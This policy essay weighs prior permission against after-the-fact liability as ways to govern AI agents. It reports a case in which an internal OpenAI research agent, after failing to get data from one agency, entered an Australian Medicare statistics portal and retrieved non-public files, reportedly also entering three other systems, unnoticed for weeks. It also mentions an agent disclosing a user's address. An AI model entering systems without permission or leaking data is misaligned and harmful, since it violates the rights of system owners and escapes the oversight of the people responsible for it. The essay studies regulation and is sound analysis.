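When Meta's agent Muse gave a Facebook user's address to a buyer on Marketplace, no refund could undo the disclosure. Similarly, if an agent emails a company's price list to a competitor, the company may lose a contract a year later without being able to prove why. Unlike a card issuer, the email provider has no duty to refund anyone.

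Having a person approve every message would be slow. Suppose a company's agent sends 5,000 messages a day, and 50 of them carry attachments to people outside the company. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all the messages would take almost 42 hours a day, while reviewing only those 50 would take 25 minutes. Even 50 may be too many for one person to review carefully, given how Anthropic's testers performed after that many requests. A list of permitted recipients needs less attention and works much like a list of permitted payees.

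Deletion can be much more like a payment if the company keeps backups. Suppose an agent erases a customer database. The company might spend €5,000 restoring it from the previous night's backup and re-entering a day's orders, or €2 million rebuilding it if there is no backup. If the contract with the agent's developer limits damages to a year's fees of €12,000, the company can recover its whole loss from the developer in the first case but only 0.6 percent of it in the second.

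A backup turns a possible disaster into a moderate loss of roughly known size. It has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or the agent could erase both copies. A system can also hold deleted files for 30 days before destroying them. Neither precaution requires anyone to approve each deletion, and both make it more realistic to rely on liability afterwards, much as spending limits do for purchases. They don't help with a leaked file, because restoring the owner's copy doesn't remove anyone else's.

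### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Entering a computer system without permission differs most from a card payment. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent did this to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On June 19, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

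OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email the next day, twelve weeks after the breach. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

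OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the agent also entered three other systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

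OpenAI could easily pay for the staff time that Services Australia spent investigating, but the payment wouldn't make the non-public files confidential again. It also wouldn't make up for the twelve weeks when the agency didn't know it had a weakness to fix and somebody else could have used it. If the files had contained patient records instead of spending statistics, money would have repaired even less of the harm.

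The delay also weakens the incentive to take care. A cardholder can find a fraudulent charge without the thief's help, but Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, whose agent caused it. OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through old runs. Ax Sharma, a security researcher whom Coker quotes, concluded that organisations should assume they can't see such behaviour in real time without dedicated monitoring. Even prompt detection might not have helped much, because an agent can copy a file in seconds.

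A developer that must pay for every incident it reports has a reason to search less thoroughly or to keep quiet. OpenAI officials withheld news of the "wiki incident" in Germany for weeks while they dealt with a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Liability for such harm therefore needs a separate duty to report it, with a penalty for silence larger than the cost of admitting the incident.

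A person who approves a card payment usually risks their own money, but someone who approves an agent's entry into another organisation's computer risks that organisation's data and may benefit from what the agent finds. Only Services Australia could have given permission to enter its system, so approval from the OpenAI researcher who set the task would not have been enough. A researcher who saw what the agent was about to do might still have stopped it.

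### Australia's response

Albanese ordered a rapid review on September 24. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* required the review to consider whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. On November 10, the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not publish the review's findings.

The Australian government plans to create an AI safety regulator and introduce legislation in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. These duties would apply even when an incident caused no measurable loss, which matters because the compensation owed for the Medicare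 breach might have been very small.

Two of the recommendations address the incentive to stay silent. One is to consider requiring developers to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and the other is to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. The protections would have to be narrow, since a developer that could avoid all liability by reporting would have less reason to prevent the next breach.

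Another recommendation is to explore a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This resembles a negligence rule, except that prosecutors rather than victims would bring the case. A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable for a technology with few settled practices.

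The Guardian reported in Bot Mutiny that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the June breach. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued there that the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are too wealthy for fines to deter them. But even a rich company gains by spending €1 million to avoid an expected fine of €2 million, so wealth alone doesn't make fines ineffective. Fines fail to deter when they are smaller than the harm or when authorities seldom impose them, and both are more likely when an agent secretly enters a computer system.

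### European duties and compensation

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess loan applicants. Under Article 14, a developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

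Human oversight under the EU AI Act usually means supervising a system rather than approving each of its actions. A recruiter can oversee software that ranks 1,000 applications without confirming each score. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers reserved this ex ante authorization of individual acts for a use in which a mistake could lead to someone's arrest.

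The oversight duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect in July. Even after those dates, an ordinary office agent that sends email or deletes files will not be high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

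Compensation rules will change sooner. EU countries must apply the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that the product was defective or caused the harm, the victim has to show only that the defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

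But the directive covers only certain harms to individuals: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Someone whose agent erases their family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but a company couldn't claim for a lost customer database. A leaked address wouldn't qualify by itself, because the directive excludes claims based only on a loss of privacy. Services Australia couldn't use the directive after a breach like the one in June, since only natural persons can claim. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the price of the wrong flight.

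The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that could have helped with some of these cases. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims by businesses where national law allowed them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whom the product directive does not cover therefore rely on contracts, data protection law and each country's rules on fault.

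### Approving a model or authorizing an act

Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of them law, put different weight on permission and liability. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a company needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would verify the models. The SAFE AI Act draft would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

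The SAFE AI Act draft therefore combines liability with advance controls. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An approval rule that applied only at release would not have covered the agent that breached the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was using it internally. Testing before internal use might have caught the risk, but the evaluators would have needed to anticipate that a routine research task could end in a break-in.

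Approving a model is different from authorizing what an agent does with it. A regulator that licenses a bank doesn't approve each of the bank's payments. The same licensed model could power one agent that can only draft emails and another that can send them, delete files and log in to outside systems. The risk depends heavily on the tools and permissions that the user or deployer adds after approval.

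An approval also covers a model's general behaviour, while authorization can take account of the circumstances of each action. Deleting a duplicate file is harmless if the original still exists, but the same command can be disastrous if the agent has mistaken the original for the duplicate. Nobody approving the model months earlier can know whether it will make that mistake.

Whoever deploys an agent can place controls on its individual acts. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and carry out without a person. It also recommends logs, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and ways to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions where necessary. The most useful limit on access to other organisations' systems may be a list of systems whose owners have given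 permission, enforced by ordinary software outside the model.

### Weil's case for stronger liability

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, contains the most developed argument for relying on liability. A negligence rule is hard to apply when even experts don't know which precautions would make a system reliably safe. Weil therefore favours strict liability for the dangers of advanced AI. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for better precautions, including ones that no regulator has thought of.

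Strict liability still breaks down if a disaster is so large that no company could pay for it, or so severe that no court is left to hear the case. Weil's answer is to charge for that risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger danger. A simplified version of the calculation is

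punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) ÷ chance of a smaller case that reaches court

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing €10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of €10 million. If there is a 1 percent chance of the model causing a smaller harm that leads to a successful lawsuit, the punitive damages should be €1 billion. The developer then expects to pay €10 million for the catastrophic risk, as it would if it could pay for the catastrophe itself. This gives the developer a reason to be careful from the start, even if no smaller harm ever occurs.

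Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. Insurance would provide money for victims, and insurers could charge careful developers less. The requirement could also work as prior permission, since a developer that couldn't find an insurer couldn't deploy its system.

Some American lawmakers favor a similar approach. Besides the SAFE AI Act draft, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

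### Causation, insolvency and uninsurable harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to prove what caused the harm. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, a user may have given it a vague instruction, and a criminal may have planted text that misled it. The developer often holds the records that would show which of these caused the harm. Duties to keep and disclose logs would help, as would presumptions like those in the EU's Product Liability Directive. A presumption that favors victims too much would make developers pay for harms they couldn't have prevented.

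Calculating punitive damages requires numbers that nobody can measure well. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the correct award in the example is €10 billion, not €1 billion. Weil's proposal is meant to avoid relying on a regulator's knowledge, but a judge or jury would have to estimate a risk that regulators and developers also struggle to estimate. The Medicare breach would be a hard test because the direct loss was small and experts could disagree enormously about how likely the same fault was to cause a disaster.

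American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If compensation for the smaller harm in the example were €5 million, punitive damages of €1 billion would be 200 times that amount.

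Punitive damages also do little to deter a developer that can't pay them. Compulsory insurance helps only if insurers are willing to provide enough cover. Insurers price car insurance using records of millions of accidents, but they have no such record for AI disasters. As with purchases, one fault could also affect every customer at once. Insurers would also have to tell which systems are safer, or the insurance would compensate victims without giving developers a reason to be careful.

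Lawmakers have handled a similar problem with nuclear power. American plant owners must buy insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared pool, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the total they owe. The public therefore carries part of the largest risks. The government also licenses and inspects the plants. That experience supports adding compulsory insurance to rules set in advance much more than it supports replacing those rules with insurance.

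Developers may also prevent the wrong harms. Punitive damages reduce the chance of catastrophe only if the precautions that prevent small harms also prevent large ones. A developer could greatly reduce its lawsuits by training its agents to avoid embarrassing emails and accidental deletions, while leaving a rare and much more serious fault in place.

### The case for permission, and its limits

The argument for requiring permission beforehand is strongest where compensation works least well. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. They argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own safety rules and that, after recent incidents, models need more examination before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). Such a check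 can stop a dangerous system before it harms anyone, even if the developer couldn't pay for the harm or the victim would never discover it.

Before approving an agent, a regulator has to know what to test. The EU could specify what strong customer authentication requires, but nobody has an equally settled test for whether an agent will enter a forbidden system when its usual sources fail. A model may also behave well in a test and badly in ordinary use, where the tools are different and the tasks longer. If the regulator approves the model, the developer may cite that approval when a victim sues, so a permission rule needs to state that approval doesn't end liability.

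The supply of skilled staff is another constraint. After Australia announced its plans, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where regulators would find people to test models and investigate incidents, according to Information Age. A regulator could hire outside testers, as the MONITOR Act proposes, but it would still need enough expertise to judge their work. Testers may also have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

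Rules that require permission can take effect too late to control a fast-moving technology. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. Developers could release several generations of models in that time. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, but someone would have to notice a danger before the Secretary could act on it.

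Delaying approval can also harm safety. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its systems before attackers do. If approval for a model that can do this takes six months, agencies may leave those weaknesses open six months longer, while attackers use unapproved models.
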